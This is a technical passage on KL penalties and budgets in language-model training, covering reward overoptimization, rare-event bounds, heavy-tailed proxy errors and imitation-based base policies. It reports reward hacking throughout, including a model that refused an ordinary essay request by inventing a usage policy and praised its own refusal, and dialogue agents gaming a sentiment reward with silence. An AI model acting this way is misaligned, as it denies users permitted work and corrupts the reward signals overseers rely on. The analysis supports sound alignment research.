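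Developers might want the penalty even if the reward were perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. A language model trained this way loses its variety and often its fluency, which researchers have seen in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. It also loses the spread of probabilities that indicates how uncertain it is. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and treat it as a separate problem from reward hacking.

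The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Suppose the only requirement is that a model never curse. The posterior is then the base policy with all cursing answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Developers can train a network to approximate this posterior, or draw answers from the base model and throw away any that contain a curse. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation to a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

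The weak point for safety is the evidence, because the formula treats the proxy reward as accurate. An overrated answer therefore gets the same boost as a good answer with the same score. β discounts all scores by the same factor, although a reward model is usually least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

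### A penalty is not a budget

With a KL budget of B, the developers instead maximize expected proxy reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the base model is at most B. The best policy again multiplies base probabilities by exp(r/β), but β is now set so that the divergence equals B. Penalties and budgets therefore lead to the same family of policies. When the proxy changes, a penalty keeps β fixed, whereas a budget keeps the divergence at B and adjusts β.

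Under a penalty, how far the policy moves depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the traffic problem with β = 1, doubling the rewards would move the policy from 0.53 to 2.17 nats and raise the probability of blocking from 0.11 to 0.41. Under a fixed budget of 0.53 nats, doubling the rewards would not change the policy. This matters for safety because if a proxy starts giving extreme scores, the policy can move much further under a penalty, but not under a budget.

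A penalty does imply a budget if the proxy reward has an upper limit. Any policy that scores at least as well as the base policy on the penalized objective must satisfy

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ (gain in expected proxy reward) / β

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is the share of answers accepted, so it can rise by at most 1 minus its starting value. Idealized training in very small, exact steps never lowers the penalized objective, so the limit holds throughout training. If the check accepts 40 percent of answers at the start and β = 0.1, the KL divergence from the starting model can be at most 6 nats.

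Both versions usually average the divergence over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could therefore mean no divergence on 99 percent of prompts and a divergence of 10 nats on the remaining 1 percent.

### What a KL budget guarantees about a rare bad event

Let p be the probability of some bad event under the base policy and x its probability under the new policy. The divergence splits exactly into a part for the event as a whole and two parts for changes within each side:

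KL(π ‖ π₀) = x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln( (1 − x)/(1 − p) ) + x · KL(inside the event) + (1 − x) · KL(outside it)

The last two terms are never negative, so the first two cannot add up to more than the budget:

x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln( (1 − x)/(1 − p) ) ≤ B

The largest x that satisfies this condition is the guaranteed upper limit on the event's probability. With p = 0.001 and a budget of 1 nat, x can reach about 0.22. The divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm of 221 is only 5.4, so a policy can stay within the budget while making the event 221 times as probable and multiplying the probability of everything else by 0.78.

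A quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from its base distribution if no action straddles its cutoff. A divergence of one nat then corresponds to q = 1/e, or about 0.37, so no event can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

| Base probability of the event | Highest probability with a 1-nat KL budget | Highest probability with a 1-nat quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
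| 1 in 100 | 0.36 | 0.027 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.0027 |
| 1 in a million | 0.095 | 0.0000027 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.059 | 0.0000000027 |

Reducing an event's probability under the base policy from one in a million to one in a billion reduces its worst-case probability a thousandfold with a quantilizer, but by less than half with a KL budget. Making the base policy extremely safe therefore does little to strengthen the KL guarantee.

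An ordinary proxy produces the worst case when it scores the bad event about 5.6β too high and gives all other answers the same score. With β = 0.1, that is an error of about 0.56 points of reward.

To close the gap and hold the one-in-a-thousand event to 0.0027, the budget would have to be much smaller, about 0.001 nats. At that setting, an answer with a base probability of one half could rise to only about 0.52, so the model could learn almost nothing. Moya and colleagues also use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, under which the probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2). At 1 nat, this allows a change of up to 0.71, so the bound is much looser than the exact calculation for rare events.

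This analysis describes the worst policy within the budget. Training may not find that policy, and if the proxy gives the bad event a low score, training will make the event rarer. Experiments are needed to determine how bad the results are in practice.

### Gao and colleagues' measured curve

The best-known measurements come from Gao and colleagues, who measured how true reward changes as a model moves away from its base policy. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold reward, in place of the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, once with reinforcement learning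 and once with best-of-N.

With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the base policy's gold reward to zero, they found that two formulas fit the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward grows at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the fall came later and the peak was higher. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small distances.

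Simple calculus puts the best-of-N peak at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement learning peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formulas then give the share of the maximum gain that remains when training stops elsewhere:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times | −300% | −30% |

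Developers who don't know the KL divergence at which performance peaks should keep the trained model close to the initial one, because stopping short of the peak loses little compared with overshooting it.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that scored highest on one small proxy out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 1,000 answers, the highest-scoring was a sentence about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold reward rose again to 0.55.

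The amount of training data mattered as well as the proxy's size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data led to higher gold rewards, consistent with a 2026 law that relates the KL budget to the amount of data. Making the policy larger had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than a smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

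### The penalty moved models along the curve without improving it

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main reinforcement learning runs. They used KL divergence only as the horizontal axis of their plots. In a separate experiment, they trained with several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and compared the resulting curves.

At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized runs, as the theory predicts, but the same gold reward. The extra proxy reward was therefore all error. A stronger penalty made the model settle at a lower KL divergence, where its gold reward matched that of an unpenalized model passing through the same divergence during training. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping, ending training before performance gets worse.

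They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, possibly because their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, already discourages large changes from one update to the next. This slows the drift away from the base policy even without an explicit penalty. The researchers say they do not know why this built-in limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty does.

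The rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution of the penalized objective shows that the reward of an answer equals β · ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ) plus a constant, so developers can skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to human comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments used seven values of β and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

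As β fell and the models moved further from the base policy, the win rate rose and then dropped. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. Models with a lower β often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. β matters in these methods mainly because it determines how far along the curve a model ends up.

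### Newer tests against reward hacking

In 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the basic design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a language model with 120 billion parameters. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges in reinforcement learning. When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, the models trained against it hacked it, raising the judge's scores while the gold standard's scores fell.

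To see whether a KL penalty would help, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against their largest judge of this kind, which has 14 billion parameters, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result across a hundredfold range of weights, but it does not rule out every penalty. The training algorithm rescales scores so that one standard deviation counts as one point, so even at a weight of 0.1, an answer one standard deviation better offsets the penalty for roughly 10 nats of divergence. A heavy enough penalty must stop the hacking, since it stops the model from changing at all. It is not known whether a penalty heavy enough to stop the hacking would still allow any improvement.

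The same study shows that the gold reward used throughout this line of experiments can itself be hacked, so a rising gold score does not prove that true reward is rising. Models trained against judges that reason before scoring earned high scores even from the gold standard model, but many of their answers were tricks. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, one model refused, invented a usage policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold standard model scored this response highly. These runs had no KL penalty, so they do not show whether one would have helped.

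With a pass-or-fail check, every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so in theory the penalized solution multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. Suppose the base model gives a correct answer 40 percent of the time, a wrong answer that passes the check 5 percent of the time, and a rejected answer the other 55 percent. With β = 0.5, these become 76, 10 and 14 percent. As β approaches zero, they approach 89, 11 and 0. Correct answers stay eight times as common as wrong answers that pass, whatever the value of β. There is no overoptimization here, because accuracy keeps rising as the penalty weakens, and a stronger penalty reduces both kinds of accepted answer by the same proportion.

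Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this result as a baseline and ask how real training departs from it. Their model has only 101,706 parameters, and its task is to multiply two single-digit numbers. There are 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the check accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. At the start, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong.

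When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a KL penalty cut the share of hacks (wrong answers that pass) to about 2.5 percent. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, so each time a wrong answer failed on another problem, the update also made it less likely on the problem where it passed. Adding a penalty with β = 0.3 pulled the model back toward its base policy, which returned the share of hacks to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

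Training can also increase hacking. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, no problem made that answer less likely, and at a higher learning rate the share of hacks rose by 60 percentage points. In that case, staying near the base policy would be an advantage. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the base model's mix of correct answers and hacks is better than the mix that training would reach. Their results come from a toy model, and the direction of the effect depended partly on the learning rate, so the figures are not forecasts for large models. They do show that a KL penalty does not always make hacking less likely.

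### KL divergence limits the size of a change, not its direction

Moya and colleagues give a general reason for these mixed results. Two situations can have the same base policy and the same automatic check, while every accepted answer that is correct in one is a hack in the other, and vice versa. The check gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same data, the same KL divergence and the same updates. An update that makes hacks rarer in one situation makes correct answers rarer in the other. Therefore, no method that relies only on the policy and the check, such as a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct answers.

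The argument rules out a guarantee, but a KL penalty can still succeed in a particular case. If developers have good reason to think that their base model seldom hacks, they can expect that staying close to it will keep hacks uncommon, within the limits of the rare-event bound. This reassurance depends on what they know about the base model. If the base model already hacks often, or if training has improved on it, the penalty pulls the model in the wrong direction. Developers need more information about which accepted answers are correct to overcome this limit, for example from auditing a sample.

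### Why some recent recipes drop the penalty

Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two model families from 2025, abandoned the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers, because it slows training and may not improve performance. Liu and colleagues also trained without it by default because they saw no gain from it.

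Dropping the KL penalty makes sense for rule-based rewards if the check is accurate. The distance from the base policy then mostly reflects what the model has learned, and limiting it makes the model less accurate. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. They propose gradient regularization rather than a return to the penalty. This method steers training toward regions where the proxy reward is more accurate.

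Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one, so that the model can keep learning. These resets weaken the guarantee even if the total budget stays the same. With a single budget of 2 nats, the probability of an event can rise from 0.001 to about 0.39. If the budget is split into two steps of 1 nat with a reset between them, the probability can rise to about 0.22 in the first step and about 0.88 in the second.

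The penalty has some uses largely unrelated to hacking. It preserves variety in a model's answers, and it lets a training run settle at a certain distance from the starting model, so nobody has to choose when to stop. As protection against a bad proxy, though, the evidence so far suggests it is mostly a form of early stopping. The rare-event bound depends only on how far the model has moved, so a model stopped at 1 nat without a penalty has the same guarantee as one kept at 1 nat by a penalty. In either case, developers need some measure of true reward to know how far to let the model move.

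The guarantee is also weak at the KL divergences that optimization typically reaches. Making an event certain when its probability under the base policy is p takes ln(1/p) nats, so a limit of B nats allows anything with a base probability of at least exp(−B) to happen every time. At 6 nats, the level of best-of-1,000, this includes anything the base policy does once in about 400 attempts. At 10 nats, it includes anything the base policy does once in about 22,000. Reinforcement learning generally uses more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. A small limit can therefore keep common failures from becoming much more common, but it offers little protection against a rare disaster that the proxy rewards. Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy, or a base policy that only imitates trusted behaviour, can weaken that protection further.

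## When staying close in KL divergence does not keep behaviour safe

Keeping a policy close to its base policy always means giving up some proxy reward, but it does not always make the policy safe. A KL budget can fail if the proxy occasionally overrates an answer by an enormous amount, or if the base policy is only a prediction of what trusted people would do. Both failures happen because a policy can make a very rare event much more common while using very little KL divergence.

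### Heavy and light tails

The upper tail of a distribution is the part that contains its largest values. A tail is light if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential function of x. It is heavy if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential:

e^(s·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

The normal distribution has a light tail. Financial returns have heavy tails, and so do power laws, where P(X > x) might fall like 1/x³. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to an unusually large total, one of them is probably enormous and the other ordinary, whereas two normally distributed quantities would probably both be fairly large. A proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an error. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, an extremely high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error.

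### Large proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

Their construction starts from a reward threshold t far out in the tail. The new policy scores above t with probability c/t, where c is the desired gain. To get there, it makes every answer above t more probable by the same factor and every other answer slightly less probable. An answer above the threshold is worth more than t, and the policy gives one c/t of the time, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. If U is the proxy reward under the base policy, the KL divergence is less than

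(c/t) · ln( 1 / P(U > t) )

The logarithm grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy, so this product shrinks to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the product stays constant. The table shows both cases for c = 10, using a power law with P(U > t) = 1/t³ and an exponential distribution, both with an average reward of 1.5.

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
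|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 6.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 6.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 6.67 |

In every row, the heavy-tailed policy raises the average reward from 1.5 to about 16.5. At t = 10,000, it still behaves like the base policy 999 times out of 1,000. In the light-tailed case, any policy that gains 10 points must have a KL divergence from the base policy of at least about 4.6 nats.

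The result carries over to language models because a reward model scores only the finished text. A policy can reweight whole answers by their scores and derive each token's probability from the reweighted distribution. The sum Z in the exponential formula is then infinite for every β, so no policy is optimal under a KL penalty. The average proxy reward can grow without limit while the penalty goes to zero.

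If the true reward has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly. These policies therefore get enormous proxy reward but about as much true reward as the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although failing to improve the true reward is not necessarily a disaster. If the true reward has a heavy tail too, its average could end up anywhere, because KL divergence hardly restricts the average of any heavy-tailed quantity. One of the researchers makes this point in the replies to their LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*.

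A cap on likelihood ratios avoids this weakness. At t = 1,000, the policy in the table makes scores above the threshold ten million times as probable as before. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence, 0.15 nats, could increase the probability of any answer by at most about 16 percent, so it could raise the average reward from 1.5 to at most 1.75.

### When the error has a light tail

Kwa and colleagues also proved a more reassuring theorem. If the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best penalized policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

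This follows from the exponential formula, in which the weight on an answer is exp((true reward + error)/β), or exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). When true reward and error are independent, the policy selects for true reward as strongly as it would without error. For example, if both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, optimizing under a penalty with β = 0.5 raises the average true reward by 2 and uses 4 nats of KL divergence. A perfect proxy would achieve the same gain with 2 nats.

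The theorem fails without independence, even if the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the proxy makes errors only on answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come more often from large errors than from exceptional answers, so strong selection picks mediocre answers whose true reward never exceeds 1.

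Dependence between a reward model's errors and the true reward may also explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that people may actively dislike the features a reward model overrates most. They also say that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved separately that the effect of harder selection depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. If the two are jointly normal and the true reward varies more than the error, harder selection still raises the true reward without limit, whatever the correlation. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly where the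 true reward is low, and selection drives the true reward to its minimum. Giving the error a lighter tail in that example makes the true reward fall faster, so the danger depends on more than how heavy the tail is.

### What tests of reward models show

A real reward model scores a finite set of possible texts, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

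Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the better guide because a chat model is a much more realistic base policy than random tokens.

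Sampling reveals little about the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's outputs, but Llama's probability of producing it is only about e^−1340. A policy that gave this answer 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by 0.026. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, huge rewards are rare but not nearly that rare. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail.

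More recent evidence also points to light tails on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) gives two examples in which a small Llama model completed a partial solution to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times. In both, the upper tail of the scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, closely followed a normal curve. These samples are too small to show whether the tail stays light for answers much rarer than one in 5,000.

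Optimization can produce a heavy tail in rewards even when ordinary sampling reveals none. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find token sequences, including meaningless ones, that a Skywork reward model would score highly. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The score from a separate reward model not used in training rose and then fell.

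Zhang and colleagues also made a proxy's tail heavier by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking, would behave the same before and after the change. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model again rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences prevented the collapse, but they are stricter than a KL penalty with the same weight, so part of the benefit may come from the policy moving less.

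Many current training tasks avoid the problem because their rewards have fixed limits. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, works with rewards between 0 and 1, and a pass-or-fail check gives only 0 or 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the base policy can raise the average of such a reward by at most about 0.07. The check may still accept wrong answers, but no single error can dominate the average.

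### How likely the heavy-tailed failure is

Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the policies in the construction. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think it is more likely that, under a penalty, proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, and true reward might then grow too.

They are less optimistic about a fixed KL budget. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks use more KL divergence, so the policy must use less elsewhere. Once nearly all of the proxy reward comes from hacks, hacking 1 percent less often reduces that reward by almost 1 percent, while lowering answer quality barely reduces it, so the policy lowers quality.

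A reader of the LessWrong post objected in the replies that a policy can learn from extreme rewards only if they occur during training, where developers could easily spot them as outliers. A co-author agreed that this was fair and replaced "impossible" with "difficult" in a statement about how hard such hacking could be to detect from a policy's actions. The co-author was more worried about future training methods in which a system works out high-reward actions internally, without trying them where people can see. The table supports the reader's point for current methods. The base policy scores above 1,000 only once in a billion answers, so training on the policy's own samples would probably never find such an answer.

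Developers can also remove the heavy tail by clipping the reward to a fixed range, as is common for Atari games. But if the true reward is heavy-tailed, clipping erases real differences between outcomes. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more common in open-ended tasks with real-world outcomes, which are also the tasks where clipping is most likely to discard something important.

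### A base policy that only imitates trusted behaviour

The other failure can occur even when the proxy's errors are small. The guarantees for KL budgets are relative to the base policy, but a language model's base policy is a prediction of human text, not human behaviour itself. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a KL constraint can fail because of this difference.

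Let τ be the trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people, and let π₀ be a model that imitates it. Training makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small, and the budget keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) small for the new policy π. Developers also want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so KL(π ‖ τ) can be infinite even when the other two divergences are small.

Suppose the trusted people never send abusive emails and the imitator sends them with probability 0.001. The imitation is nearly perfect, with KL(τ ‖ π₀) about 0.001 nats. Yet by the rare-event bound, a KL budget of 1 nat would let the new policy send them 22 percent of the time.

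Uncertainty is a reason for a good predictor to keep such probabilities above zero. A Bayesian predictor takes a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses about the people it imitates. In a new kind of situation, hypotheses that agree on all the past data can disagree about what happens next, so the average leaves some probability on each of their predictions. If the predictor gives more weight to simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends, it is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. An optimizer can then find simple behaviour that earns a high reward and make it much more probable.

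### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that treats every computer program as a hypothesis. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first message in a new language.

Take any hypothesis about how people behave. One can write a modified version that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that the person will switch to earning as much proxy reward as possible. The modified program is longer by at most

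Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits

U is now the proxy reward function, v is the reward the program aims for, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The search needs the product v·ξ as an input, where ξ is the predictor's probability for the history so far. Cohen and colleagues note that this term is hard to interpret, but varying v slightly can make the number easier to describe.

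Until E happens, the original hypothesis and the modified one fit the data equally well, so no amount of evidence changes their relative weight. When E occurs, the predictor must give the switch a probability of at least 2^−Δ. For any target v below the best achievable reward, there is therefore a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ predictor) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats

This holds even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. The optimizer can imitate the predictor without adding any KL divergence until something new happens, then use its whole KL budget at once.

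If Δ is 20 bits, for example, making the switch with certainty uses at most 13.9 nats. With a budget of 1 nat, a policy could still switch nearly 10 percent of the time. Keeping the probability below one in a thousand would require a budget of about 0.006 nats for the system's entire working life, which would leave it almost no room to improve on its base policy.

The proof also bounds the largest likelihood ratio at 2^Δ, so an imitated base policy weakens quantilizers too. A quantilizer with q = 2^−Δ could make the switch every time, while one with q = 0.1 could make it at most ten times as often as the predictor would.

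Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures the total probability moved, makes the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are best for the proxy reward. It can do this even if the base policy is a perfect copy of trusted behaviour and never takes those actions. A finite KL budget, by contrast, rules out any action that the base policy never takes.

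### Why more training data barely helps

Using a larger dataset to make the imitation more accurate may not solve the problem, because the amount of data affects the bound only through K(E). The simplest events happen early, so later events must be more complicated to be new.

This effect is extremely weak because reaching a certain time step is itself a new event, and some very large numbers, such as ten to the power of a million, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

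More data helps in familiar situations, where the predictor can learn that people never do a certain thing. But the theorem concerns unprecedented situations, and an optimizer needs only one of them. Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

### The Mixtral experiment

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text. Their agent writes the teacher's lines in a dialogue, and Mixtral writes the student's. Mixtral is also the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a classifier rates the reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounds, and that rating is the agent's reward. The dialogue ends after 256 tokens.

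The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but found no value that worked, because a low penalty had little effect once the agent found a high-scoring strategy and a high one stopped it from learning. They therefore built a KL budget for the whole dialogue into the agent's network. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

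An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, and the student answered with silence. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more turns into the dialogue. The 10-nat limit was too small for agents to make the spacing change, and those agents did not always get empty replies, but they used almost all of their 10 nats moving toward the same pattern.

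GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

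With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain only if the base model produces it in at least about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly respond to a student with silence even that often. They conclude that the agent is probably further from the human data than it is from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often such conversations occur in the data. Without that figure, we cannot tell whether the behaviour comes from a fault in Mixtral's imitation of humans or from the general weakness of a 10-nat budget.

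The experiment also does not test the theorem's requirement that the best policies for a proxy are usually simple. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded in this task. The results do show that an optimizer can push a strong text predictor into a simple, unhelpful pattern within a modest KL budget.

### Total KL divergence matters more than KL per token

The agents used most of their KL budget in the first few replies. After several silent turns, Mixtral predicts more silence, so continuing the pattern adds hardly any KL divergence. An average over the whole dialogue makes this hard to see, because it spreads a single large change over many tokens that add little divergence.

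Cohen and colleagues checked this by training the agents further on 512-token dialogues with the same total budget, which lowered the average for a 20-nat agent from about 0.08 to 0.04 nats per token. Empty replies became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about equally frequent with the 10-nat budget. If the per-token average determined their behaviour, the agents should have behaved more like the base model.

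A policy's KL divergence from its base policy adds up over successive tokens, and the total limits how probable a whole course of action can become. With a limit of 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token answer can diverge by 20 nats in total. That is enough for the policy to always do something its base policy would do once in about 485 million attempts. A per-token limit therefore becomes weaker as systems write longer answers or work longer on a task.

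### How well the argument fits current models

Language models meet one of the theorem's assumptions, since their base policies come from predicting human text. They also resemble the cautious predictor to some extent. The usual training objective heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something that then occurs, so training discourages it from ruling out unlikely continuations. But a neural network is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and nobody knows how many bits a switch to harmful behaviour would take in a real model.

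Some imitators have the opposite fault and are too confident in unfamiliar states. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts in simulated robot tasks. Away from the demonstrations, the variance of the networks' predictions fell close to zero, even when the predictions were poor. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.01, a policy with the same spread whose average action differs by one unit has a KL divergence of 5,000 nats. The penalty then keeps the robot close to a bad prediction and makes learning slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with an imitator whose uncertainty grows in unfamiliar states. This improved performance but also made the imitator more like the open-minded predictor in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

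The theorem also assumes that earning close to the maximum proxy reward is unsafe and that the optimizer is capable enough to do so. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the task. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues judged that neither the base models nor the training methods of the time were strong enough to show the full failure, but this becomes less reassuring as both improve.

KL penalties can still be useful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy did much better when trained with a KL penalty than without one. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, found that penalty weights of just 0.001 to 0.005 made training more stable and made scores on recorded tasks a better predictor of success on live ones. Stronger penalties can reduce performance, however. In mathematics training, *PrAg-PO*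 (2026) found that a weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy, because it kept the model too close to its starting point.

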